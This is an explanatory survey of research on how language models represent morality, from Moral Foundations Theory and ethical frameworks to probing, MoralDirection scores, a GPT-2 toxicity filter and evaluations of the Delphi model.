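# One moral scale or several: how language models represent morality, and what can be recovered from their embeddings

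## What does it mean to represent morality on one scale or on several?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text, usually by predicting the next word. It represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby positions. People often praise, blame and make excuses in writing, so these vectors contain some information about morality, and researchers have tried to find out how much and in what form.

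A binary, or one-scale, representation of morality places every act on a single line from wrong to right. A pluralist representation records several distinct moral concerns at once instead of one overall verdict. Early work looked for a single scale. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) argue that such a scale ignores the differences between people and the conflicts between their values.

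### Four things a vector might carry

The sentence "The nurse told her patient's employer about his illness" is morally relevant, unlike "The nurse took the lift to the third floor." Most people would call the nurse's disclosure wrong, and fairly seriously so. The main concern is betrayal, with some harm mixed in. Readers may differ about why it is wrong. Some may say that nurses owe their patients confidentiality, others that the man will probably lose his job. Moral relevance, degree of wrongness, type of concern and kind of reason are four separate pieces of information, and a vector might encode one without the others.

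Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, looked for moral relevance, polarity (positive or negative) and concern (ten finer moral categories) in the vectors of single words. They averaged the vectors of a list of seed words for each category, then assigned any other word to the category with the nearest average. They tested the method by leaving out one seed word at a time and classifying it. With vectors from 1990s books, the method separated relevant from irrelevant words 84% of the time and positive from negative words 90% of the time (chance is 50% for both). It chose correctly among the ten finer categories 59% of the time (chance is 10%), and 40% of the time with vectors from a smaller collection of American English.

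The concern at stake is evidently harder to identify than the verdict, though accuracy is well above chance. The 84% for relevance may partly measure emotional charge, because Xie and colleagues picked as their irrelevant words those that people rate as emotionally neutral. They also found a correlation of 0.43 between the polarity their method predicted and human ratings of how pleasant a word is, though they point out that the two can differ, since "dessert" is pleasant but has nothing to do with morals. Their scheme does not include the kind of reason, which a single word can hardly express.

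### Why a graded score is still one scale

Replacing the labels "right" and "wrong" with a score between −1 and +1 adds information about degree, but still places every text on a single dimension. Two texts with the same score become indistinguishable, even if they are good or bad for different reasons.

Park and colleagues use the debate on immigration to show what a single moral scale leaves out. The debate involves fairness, as when someone wants equal opportunities for everyone, and loyalty, as when someone worries about preserving a shared identity. Suppose the statement "The city should give newcomers the same claim to public housing as families who have lived here for generations" scores +0.8 for fairness, because it supports equal treatment, and −0.6 for loyalty, because it denies priority to the existing community. Anna gives fairness a weight of 0.75 and loyalty 0.25, while Ben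 gives fairness 0.25 and loyalty 0.75. If each person's verdict is the weighted sum of the two scores, Anna's is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.45 and Ben's is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −0.25. The table compares this statement with a dull one, "The city should answer housing letters within a month." All the numbers are invented.

| Statement | Fairness | Loyalty | Anna | Ben | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
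| Equal claim to housing | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Prompt answers to letters | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A one-scale representation fitted to average opinion gives both statements +0.10. Neither Anna nor Ben holds that view of the housing statement, and the score makes a bitter dispute look the same as a matter on which everyone agrees. Anyone with the two separate scores and a set of weights can compute the single score, but no one can recover the two scores from the single one, because infinitely many pairs produce +0.10.

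One scale works well enough when the concerns all point the same way. If an act scores badly on every concern, any positive weights will make it wrong, and Anna and Ben will differ only over how wrong it is. One scale loses the most information in contested cases, where the concerns point in different directions.

### Moral Foundations Theory

A pluralist representation needs a list of concerns, and most of the work on language models takes its list from Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), a theory in moral psychology. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) contrast the theory with monism, the view that morality comes down to one thing. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that this was justice, while others have proposed sensitivity to harm. MFT lists several concerns, called foundations, and explains each as a response to a long-standing problem that human ancestors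 faced.

The theory's founders compared the foundations to taste receptors, because all people have the same few kinds even though their cuisines differ greatly. Similarly, according to MFT, people are born prepared to learn certain moral concerns, and each culture develops some of them more than others. Each foundation has a virtue pole and a vice pole, for ten elements in all.

| Foundation | Virtue pole | Vice pole | Ancestral problem | Predicted group |
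| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Care | Harm | Protecting children | Individualising |
| Fairness | Fairness | Cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Individualising |
| Loyalty | Loyalty | Betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Binding |
| Authority | Authority | Subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Binding |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Purity | Degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Binding |

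Xie and colleagues use these ten elements as their categories, and one of their results shows why the moral concern matters separately from the verdict. By their method, the category closest to the word "abortion" changed from degradation to cheating around 1890. Both are vice poles, so a measure of polarity alone could detect a change in degree but not the change from one concern to another.

The grouping in the last column comes from *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), which calls care and fairness "individualising" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they tie people into groups and roles. Across four studies, political liberals relied mainly on the individualising foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly. In one study, 1,613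 adults rated how relevant each concern was to their judgements. Another used word counts from the sermons of liberal and conservative churches.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) predicts from the grouping that care should lie closer to fairness than to authority inside a model. This goes beyond the original finding, which was about people. People who value loyalty also tend to value authority, but it does not follow that texts about loyalty resemble texts about authority.

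Graham and colleagues expected the list of foundations to change, and they mention a proposal for a sixth, liberty, whose vice pole is oppression. Some of the evidence for it came from *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012), which studied 11,994 Americans who described themselves as libertarians. They endorsed individual liberty more strongly than liberals or conservatives did, and every other moral principle more weakly. When the researchers sorted respondents by their answers alone, one group, about 60% libertarian, averaged 4.67 on lifestyle liberty and 0.65 on purity. The group where liberals predominated averaged 3.95 on lifestyle liberty but only 2.44 on economic liberty, which suggests that liberty may itself be more than one concern. A later revision of MFT split fairness into equality and proportionality. Some psychologists reject the approach and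 hold that all the foundations reduce to perceived harm.

### Deontology and utilitarianism

Philosophy, more than psychology, deals with the kinds of reasons behind moral verdicts. An ethical framework is a theory of what makes acts right. Deontology is the family of views that whether an act is right depends on duties or rules, not only on outcomes. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes.

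The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the contrast with a case called Transplant. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. A sixth patient is healthy and could supply all the organs, but would have to be killed. If the five lives saved and the one lost are all that matter, consequentialism requires the killing. The most familiar kinds of deontology forbid it, however much good it would do.

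Both answers in Transplant appeal to care, one for the healthy patient and the other for the five. A vector that recorded only foundations could therefore be the same whichever side a writer took. Foundations are categories of moral concern, whereas ethical frameworks classify how a concern can justify a verdict.

A deontological theory can use one moral scale and a utilitarian theory can use several, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) show. On a common reading, the deontologist Immanuel Kant derived all duties from one principle. Many utilitarians recognise a single value, such as pleasure, but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that utilitarians can take a "vector view of utility", in which pleasures or desires differ in quality as well as amount. Others hold that welfare is itself a list of separate goods.

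W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, is the clearest case of a deontologist with several basic duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five: to keep promises, to repair past wrongs, to return favours, to promote the general good, and not to harm others. Ross called them prima facie duties, meaning considerations that count for or against an act and that a person must weigh in the particular case. Unlike Kant, who held that lying is always wrong, Ross thought it permissible to lie to a would-be murderer who asks where one's friend is, because the benefit far outweighs the wrong of the lie. He also gave the duties unequal starting weights, with the duty not to harm above the duty to do good.

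Ross's list of duties includes promoting the general good, so a deontologist may argue from outcomes. Some consequentialists also count respect for rights among the outcomes to maximise. This makes utilitarian and deontological texts hard to tell apart by vocabulary, because either may mention benefits or rights.

Philosophical pluralism, the claim that there are several basic values, is also different from psychological pluralism, which is about what people treat as moral. A philosophical pluralist need not think that every system of values is equally true. Graham and colleagues describe their project as "descriptive, not normative". They want to explain what people moralise, and take no position on who is right, so someone could use MFT to describe other people's morality while believing that only welfare matters. Graham and colleagues list immigration and sexual deviance among the things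 that now trigger the purity foundation. A model that detects purity in a speech against immigrants has identified the speaker's concern, but its vectors can't show whether that concern deserves any weight.

### Vectors, directions and probes

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word or sentence. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

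cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sentence embeddings of Park and colleagues have 1,024 coordinates, but two are enough to show how the methods work. These vectors are invented:

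| Sentence | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| She comforted a crying child | (3, 4) |
| He split the prize equally | (3, −4) |
| He kicked a dog | (−3, 4) |
| She cheated at cards | (−3, −4) |

Each vector has length 5. The cosine similarity between comforting the child and kicking the dog is (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28. Between comforting the child and splitting the prize it is (9 − 16) / 25 = −0.28. By this measure, comforting a child is more like kicking a dog than like dividing a prize fairly. This is because the child and dog sentences are both about the treatment of the vulnerable, and subject matter has the larger coordinate in this example. Cosine similarity reflects everything a vector encodes, and the moral verdict may be a small part of that.

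Researchers isolate one property by looking for a direction, a line through the space along which that property varies. Yu and colleagues find theirs by subtracting one average from another. In the example, the two right acts average (3, 0) and the two wrong acts average (−3, 0), so the difference is (6, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A sentence's score is the dot product of its vector with this direction, which is 3 for each of the right acts and −3 for each of the wrong ones. "He pocketed a colleague's pen", at (−1, −4), would score −1, which makes it a milder wrong on the same line.

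Kicking a dog and cheating at cards have the same score on the right–wrong direction. Subtracting the average of the two fairness sentences from the average of the two care sentences gives another direction, (0, 1), on which the two acts score 4 and −4. A one-scale representation keeps only the right–wrong score. In real models, the direction for a property usually involves many coordinates rather than one, so researchers have to estimate it from examples.

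A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors to test whether a property can be read from them. A linear probe computes w · x + b for each vector x and predicts "right" when the result is positive. Training adjusts w and b to fit a set of labelled examples, and the researcher then tests how well the probe predicts the labels of new ones. For example, if w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and the sentence "He returned a lost wallet" has the vector (2, −3), the result is 2, so the probe classes the sentence as right.

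Many experiments use hidden states instead of finished embeddings. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a hidden state is the vector it holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). Yu and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. Since the vectors change from layer to layer, a direction may be easier to detect in the middle layers than in the last ones.

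What a probe finds depends heavily on which categories the researcher chooses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Similarly, a poor result for "loyalty" might mean that a model has no such category, or that it sorts the same cases into different categories. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the property and the data.

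### Three senses of "recovered"

Researchers who report recovering moral structure from a model may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the structure is visible in the vectors without labels, that a probe trained with labels can decode it, or that the model uses it when it answers.

Structure is visible without labels if the vectors fall into groups. A researcher clusters or plots the vectors, then checks whether the groups match the moral labels. This method can miss real structure, as the four invented sentences show. Their vectors sit at the corners of a rectangle 6 units wide and 8 tall. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups points to keep them as close as possible to their group's average. Set to find two groups, it would put the care sentences in one and the fairness sentences in the other, because the gap between those pairs is the larger one.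 The groups would not distinguish right from wrong, although a linear probe separates them perfectly. In a real model, sentences could easily differ more by topic or tone than by right and wrong, with the same result.

Decoding with labels is the weaker requirement. Lee and colleagues define a property as linearly represented at a layer if some set of weights and a constant can predict it from the vectors there with an average error below a chosen limit. A probe can meet this standard without detecting the property itself. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe may detect something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. If the wrong acts in a training set are described in harsher words than the right ones, a moral probe may be detecting harsh words. Even when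 a probe does detect the property, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a high score shows that the information is available, not how much it shapes the representation.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene. The common method is steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and watching how its answers change. In the invented example, adding −6 times the right–wrong direction to "He split the prize equally" moves it from (3, −4) to (−3, −4), the same point as cheating at cards. If the model's verdict on the fair split then changes to wrong, the direction affects its answers. If the verdict stays the same, the probe found information that has little effect on it, at least at that layer.

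This second outcome does occur. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many smaller features. The experimenters ranked these features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that appeared in both rankings changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that appeared only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

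The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether four models represent the broader category a thing belongs to. Linear methods could read the category from all four. In two models from Meta's Llama family, the same directions also had a fairly strong influence on the words the model predicted. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable but the influence was weak. Neither experiment dealt with morality, but a moral probe rests on the same kind of evidence. Its accuracy on one model is a poor guide to whether that model, let alone another, uses the same direction to judge an act.

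## Can a right–wrong scale be recovered from embeddings?

The search for a right–wrong scale in sentence embeddings began largely with a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues had shown that word vectors trained on ordinary text reproduce human stereotypes, such as the idea that women are less suited to prestigious jobs. The Darmstadt group reasoned from this that if embeddings pick up people's prejudices from text, they should also pick up their moral norms.

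### The Moral Choice Machine

In 2019, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, in *The Moral Choice Machine*, turned this idea into a procedure for scoring actions. They used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. They put a verb into a question, such as "Should I harm?", and compared the question's vector with the vectors of two answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The score for a question q is the difference between two cosine similarities:

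score(q) = cos(yes, q) − cos(no, q)

A positive score means the question lies closer to "yes". The wording of the question affects the result, so they used ten questions for each verb, including "Is it okay to …?", "May I …?" and "Is it polite to …?", each with matching answers.

Suppose that "Should I harm?" has a cosine similarity of 0.52 with its "yes" answer and 0.61 with its "no" answer. Its score is 0.52 − 0.61 = −0.09. If "Is it okay to harm?" has similarities of 0.45 and 0.50, its score is −0.05. The other eight questions are scored the same way, and the ten scores are added. The similarities here are invented, but Jentzsch and colleagues report an actual total of −0.730 for "harm". *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal version, reports the average over the ten questions instead, which is −0.073 for "harm", 0.034 for "smile" and −0.051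 for "murder".

Murder therefore comes out milder than harm and even "rot" (−0.055), so the order among bad verbs is a poor guide to how bad they are. The sign of a score is also an unreliable guide to whether a verb is good or bad, because the line between the two groups falls at about −0.02 instead of 0. The good verbs average almost exactly 0, so many of them lie closer to "no" than to "yes".

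To check the scores, Jentzsch and colleagues compared them with word associations. Psychologists measure these with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair a concept with pleasant or unpleasant words. The researchers combined word lists from several such experiments into a positive and a negative list. The positive list includes "honest" and "loyal", but also "sunrise", "diploma" and "vacation". The negative list includes "murder" and "evil", but also "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit". Using word vectors trained on Google News, they calculated each verb's average cosine similarity to the positive words minus its average similarity to the negative ones. They did this for about 20,000 verbs and called the 50 highest "Dos" and the 50 lowest "Don'ts". The Dos include "thank" and "comfort", but also "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee". The Don'ts include "murder" and "slander",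 but also "miscount" and "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame.

Across these 100 verbs, the word associations and the question scores correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This result compares two sets of embeddings. People supplied the word lists, but nobody judged whether the verbs were right or wrong. The choice of extremes accounts for nearly all of the agreement. Based on the published averages and spreads, a variable recording only which list a verb came from would correlate with the question score at about 0.72. The two methods separate the same two groups of verbs, but there is little evidence that they order the verbs similarly within each group.

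### What "deontological" meant

Jentzsch and colleagues described their result as deontological reasoning extracted from text. By this they meant only judging whether an action is right or wrong in itself. They considered only actions without context, which in practice meant single verbs. On that definition, a low score for "lie" counts as deontological knowledge.

A deontologist needs to know much more, including who owes a duty to whom, when the duty lapses and which duty gives way when two conflict. Ross's example of lying to protect a friend involves such a conflict. Separate scores for "lie" and "protect my friend" don't determine which matters more in that situation.

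The scores also don't show why something is rated good or bad. A utilitarian who believes that lies usually do harm would put "lie" at the bad end of the scale, just as a deontologist would. Telling the two apart requires cases where following the rule leads to a worse outcome than breaking it, as in later tests of duty-based reasoning.

The journal version added some context by scoring phrases as well as verbs. This separated "kill time" (0.009) from "kill people" (−0.047), which a score for "kill" alone could not do. Other results were strange. "Torture prisoners" scored slightly positive, at 0.003, while "pursue the truth" scored −0.049, below "kill people". "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" both scored low, and "eat animal products" had the lowest score of all the phrases, at −0.061. Schramowski and colleagues concede that the ranking is questionable when it compares entirely different actions,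 though they think it works for one action in different contexts. Even there it can fail, since having a gun to defend oneself ranked below having a gun to hunt animals.

They also retrained the encoder on other collections of text to look for changes in moral attitudes. As one might expect, "go to church" ranked higher after training on religious books and national constitutions (11th) than after training on news from 1987 (94th). But after training on books from 1510 to 1699, "torture myself" and "torture my friend" ranked second and third. The top phrase after training on the 1987 news was "smile to my friend", which does not occur in that collection. Its score must come from related wording or from the encoder's earlier training, so these rankings are weak evidence about the morals of any period.

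### What changed with BERT

BERT is a language model, released by Google in 2018, that was trained to fill in words hidden from a text. A variant called Sentence-BERT produces vectors for whole sentences. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) kept the questions, answers and verb lists of the Moral Choice Machine but replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with Sentence-BERT.

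With a better encoder, the correlation with word associations rose from 0.73 to 0.88, and the gap between the averages of the Dos and Don'ts grew from about two standard deviations to about three and a half. The correlation again mainly reflects the separation between the two lists, since list membership alone would give roughly 0.87. The lists still came from the older word vectors, so the better encoder sharpened the same distinction, and the experiment could not show whether that distinction was moral.

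### MoralDirection

The same paper tried a second scoring method, which Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) developed into MoralDirection in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. MoralDirection drops the answers "yes" and "no" and looks for a single direction in the question vectors.

The calculation starts from the 64 verbs listed in the supplement (the number in the main text is 54). About 24 are approving or pleasant, such as "thank" and "hug". Another 24 are harsh, such as "murder" and "slander", and the rest are mixed, including "eat", "travel", "lie" and "steal". The researchers put each verb into the ten questions of the Moral Choice Machine, embedded every question with a large version of BERT, and averaged the ten vectors to get one vector per verb.

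They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the verb vectors and x̄ is their average, the first component is the vector m of length 1 that maximizes the variance of m · (xᵢ − x̄). Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones. The score of a new phrase with vector u is the dot product u · m.

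This calculation uses no information about morality. In the four invented sentences from the introduction, the first coordinate was 3 for right acts and −3 for wrong ones, and the second was 4 for care and −4 for fairness. The variance is 9 along the right–wrong axis and 16 along the care–fairness axis, so the first component is the care–fairness axis, with 16 / 25 = 64% of the variance. A researcher who read it as a moral score would give kicking a dog the same score as comforting a child. The method finds a right–wrong direction only if the chosen examples differ more in rightness than in any other respect.

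The calculation also doesn't determine which end of the direction is good. In the 2019 paper, "kill people" scored +8.95 and "smile" scored −7.44. In 2021 the researchers gave bad actions negative scores and divided every score by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that the scale runs from −1 to 1. Converting the 2019 figures this way puts "kill people" at −1, "lie" at −0.21 and "smile" at 0.83.

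Schramowski and colleagues report that the first component explains 25.64% of the variance, which they acknowledge is fairly low, although they also write that it explains the majority. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.11% and the second 7.86%, so no single direction stood out.

Their best argument for calling the first component moral is a comparison with human judgements. They wrote 117 questions, some with a bare verb ("Should I kill?") and most with context ("Should I kill time?"). Two groups answered yes or no: 29 volunteers at Darmstadt, and 234 people in ten countries recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers rescaled the share of "yes" answers so that −1 means everyone said no and 1 means everyone said yes. BERT's scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the Darmstadt group and 0.79 for the Mechanical Turk group. The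 second and third components correlated with the Darmstadt answers at only 0.03 and −0.01.

| Action | BERT's score | Darmstadt group | Online group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
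| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

These are strong correlations for a direction derived from a few dozen verbs, though they leave about 40% of the variance in people's answers unexplained. BERT's score for helping old people is close to neutral, and its score for eating meat is far below either group's. The human scores measure how much people agree, not how serious an act is, so stealing money and killing people both score −1.0 in the Darmstadt group. Also, someone who answers yes to "Should I have savings?" is probably thinking of prudence, not morals.

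A second test used 966 pairs of similar statements from a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. In one pair, the speaker shoots at a paper target in the first statement and at a person in the second. The MoralDirection score was higher for the acceptable statement in 84.16% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence than the verb lists because most of the wording stays the same within a pair. All these results are for English. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) later applied the method to four other languages and to subtitles.

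### How far the result depends on the verbs

Principal component analysis uses no labels, but most of the verbs came from the earlier lists of Dos and Don'ts, and choosing them from those lists was a form of labelling. This choice may have helped the moral scale appear in BERT's vectors. To test its effect, Schramowski and colleagues drew three random sets of 64 verbs from the thousand most common in English. The first components of these sets correlated with the human answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01.

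Among ordinary verbs, the largest difference is sometimes related to right and wrong and sometimes not. The first component, which captures this difference, explained only 14 to 15% of the variance in these sets. With a fresh set of Dos and Don'ts that shared no verbs with the original, the new first component correlated at 0.92 with the old one. The direction is stable as long as someone has already sorted the verbs into good and bad. These results support the claim that a researcher can decode a right–wrong scale from BERT with a little guidance, but give only patchy support to the claim that the scale is visible without it.

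### A filter for toxic text

Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to stop OpenAI's GPT-2 from producing abusive text. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of likely continuations. At each step, their filter added each candidate to the text so far, embedded the result with BERT and computed its moral score. It removed candidates that brought the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five.

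They tested the filter on 100,000 opening phrases from RealToxicityPrompts, with several continuations for each. The Perspective API, an automatic rating tool, classified which continuations were toxic. When the opening phrase was itself toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time. With the filter at a threshold of 0, the figure was 31%. Part of that drop came from a change in how GPT-2's words were selected, which alone lowered the figure to 71%. For harmless opening phrases, the filter reduced the rate from 29% to 7% under the same settings. The best competing method reached 49% for toxic openings and 17% for harmless ones.

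The direction is evidently useful, but the test is a poor measure of moral knowledge. The Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A filter that only detected harsh language would do well by that standard. The experiment also doesn't show whether either model uses a moral direction of its own, because it used BERT's vectors only to grade text that GPT-2 had written.

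### Right and wrong, or pleasant and unpleasant?

The ten questions are the same for every verb, so the averaged vectors differ only because the verbs do. The verbs at one end include "cuddle", "cheer" and "smile", and those at the other include "torture", "poison" and "slaughter". The two groups differ in how pleasant they are as well as how right. When two properties rise and fall together across all the examples, principal component analysis can't distinguish them and returns one direction for both.

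Several scores seem to reflect pleasantness more than morality. In the 2019 results from BERT, where a higher number is worse, "eat dirt" scored 5.40, almost the same as "steal other's work" at 5.46 and well above "lie to my husband" at 2.98. Eating dirt is disgusting, but it wrongs nobody. Pleasant words also raised scores in the Moral Choice Machine, which used an older encoder. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but when Schramowski and colleagues described the people as good, the score rose to −0.035. With seven flattering adjectives it reached 0.019, on the good side of the scale, although harming lovely people is no better than harming people in general and is arguably worse.

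The tone of individual words does not explain everything, however. In BERT's 2019 results, "kill" scored 7.40 but "kill time" scored −2.32, on the good side, although "time" is hardly pleasant enough to offset "kill". The pairs of similar statements are also evidence against the idea that the score just adds up the tone of the words. The score could still reflect the tone of the whole statement, because shooting a person is more unpleasant to read about than shooting a paper target, as well as more wrong.

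Xie and colleagues treated the correlation between their polarity scores and ratings of pleasantness as a sign that their method worked, on the assumption that morally repulsive ideas feel unpleasant. This is a reasonable first check, but the correlation would be at least as high if the method measured only pleasantness.

A better test uses examples in which the two properties vary independently. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya did this for moral and grammatical goodness in *Value Entanglement* (2026). They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the 68 sentences were almost unrelated. The researchers then computed a moral direction in an OpenAI embedding model from separate sets of good and bad acts, and a grammatical direction from correct and incorrect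 sentences.

Scores on the moral direction had a correlation of 0.82 with people's moral ratings and −0.01 with their grammar ratings. So at least in this newer model, the moral direction is not a general scale of approval that covers both grammatical sentences and good deeds. Scores on the grammatical direction had a correlation of only 0.14 with the grammar ratings and 0.68 with the moral ratings, even though that direction came from examples chosen to differ in grammar. A direction can therefore mainly measure something other than the property a researcher built it to capture, which is the worry about MoralDirection.

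Pleasantness is a separate issue from grammar. Cho and colleagues note that moral wrongs are also unpleasant, so scores that seem to measure morality may measure pleasantness instead. Some of their other sentences suggest a way to separate the two. In one, a hospital worker who has stayed four hours late and missed the last train admits giving a patient the wrong dose. In another, the worker has had a quiet shift and stays silent while the night nurse takes the blame. The first has worse circumstances but better conduct. If MoralDirection's scores followed conduct rather than circumstances across many such pairs, the case for a moral scale would be much stronger. Researchers could also ask people to rate the original 117 questions for pleasantness, then check whether BERT's scores still predict the yes and no answers among equally pleasant actions.

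Even a direction that passed those tests would give every sentence a score, because a dot product always produces a number. In the 2019 results, "travel to Germany" scored 3.00, marginally worse than "lie to my husband". Schramowski and colleagues suggest that historical material in Wikipedia may be responsible. That might explain why Germany has unpleasant associations in BERT's vectors, but a trip there is not a moral matter, and the method has no step for setting such sentences aside. A score near 0 doesn't identify them, since people's answers also average 0 when they are evenly split, as the Darmstadt group was over eating meat. Anyone who wants to read the score as a moral judgement first needs a separate way to decide whether the sentence calls for one.

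## What does a single moral score leave out?

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is a language model trained to judge acts, unlike the model MoralDirection uses. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Nearly 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The researchers multiplied the rules by adding context, turning statements into questions and writing negated versions, so the number of separate human judgements is much smaller than 1.7 million.

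Delphi takes a description of an act and outputs one of three classes (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase. "Killing a bear" gets "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" gets "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" gets "it's wrong". A single verdict can therefore reflect context. The phrase sometimes indicates a reason, as when throwing a metal ball is "dangerous" and throwing a meatball is "rude", but it rarely covers more than one concern.

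In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. For Delphi's figure, they had three crowdworkers judge each of 1,000 answers, and counted an answer as correct if at least two found it plausible. In a contested case, "it's okay" and "it's wrong" might both count as correct. The researchers also scored Delphi's classes automatically, once with all three separate and once with "good" and "discretionary" merged. Only the first score measures whether Delphi can tell an admirable act from a merely permissible one.

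### The principles behind the verdicts

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested whether Delphi's verdicts followed any general principles. They rewrote three psychological questionnaires as statements that Delphi could classify, with several wordings for most items. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, care and fairness scored highest, followed by authority, purity and loyalty. On the second questionnaire, personal autonomy scored higher than religion and community. The third separates two parts of utilitarianism, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally and the belief that harming some people is acceptable for a greater good. Delphi's answers supported every item on the first part and none on the second.

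Fraser and colleagues point out that young, liberal, well-educated Westerners tend to have this profile, and that the crowdworkers who supplied the labels mostly fit that description. The match is plausible but indirect, because none of the datasets recorded the crowdworkers' politics. The ranking of foundations also has a weak point. Delphi's output agreed with all the concrete statements in the questionnaire, including "I am proud of my country's history", so the researchers had to distinguish the foundations by counting how often it rejected milder opposites such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history". Part of loyalty's low score may reflect how Delphi handles words like "sometimes".

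Delphi's answers to the dilemmas fitted the profile less well. It classed pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers to one as acceptable, although its answers on harming people for a greater good suggested otherwise. It classed pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar as wrong, along with the sacrifice in eight other cases. People who base their morals on autonomy tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi classed all five such acts as wrong. It did the same for 11 of 16 odd habits, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, so, like MoralDirection, it does not reliably separate moral matters from non-moral ones.

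Fraser and colleagues needed many questions to find this profile, because very different principles can lead to the same verdict. Delphi rates running over one person to save four as better than running over four to save one. A utilitarian and a deontologist would both accept that ranking, though the deontologist would probably call both acts wrong.

### Reporting norms or issuing them

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it models what people believe about right and wrong, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject this description in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. A system that generates such judgements therefore issues norms, whatever its builders intend, and treats its annotators' average opinion as correct.

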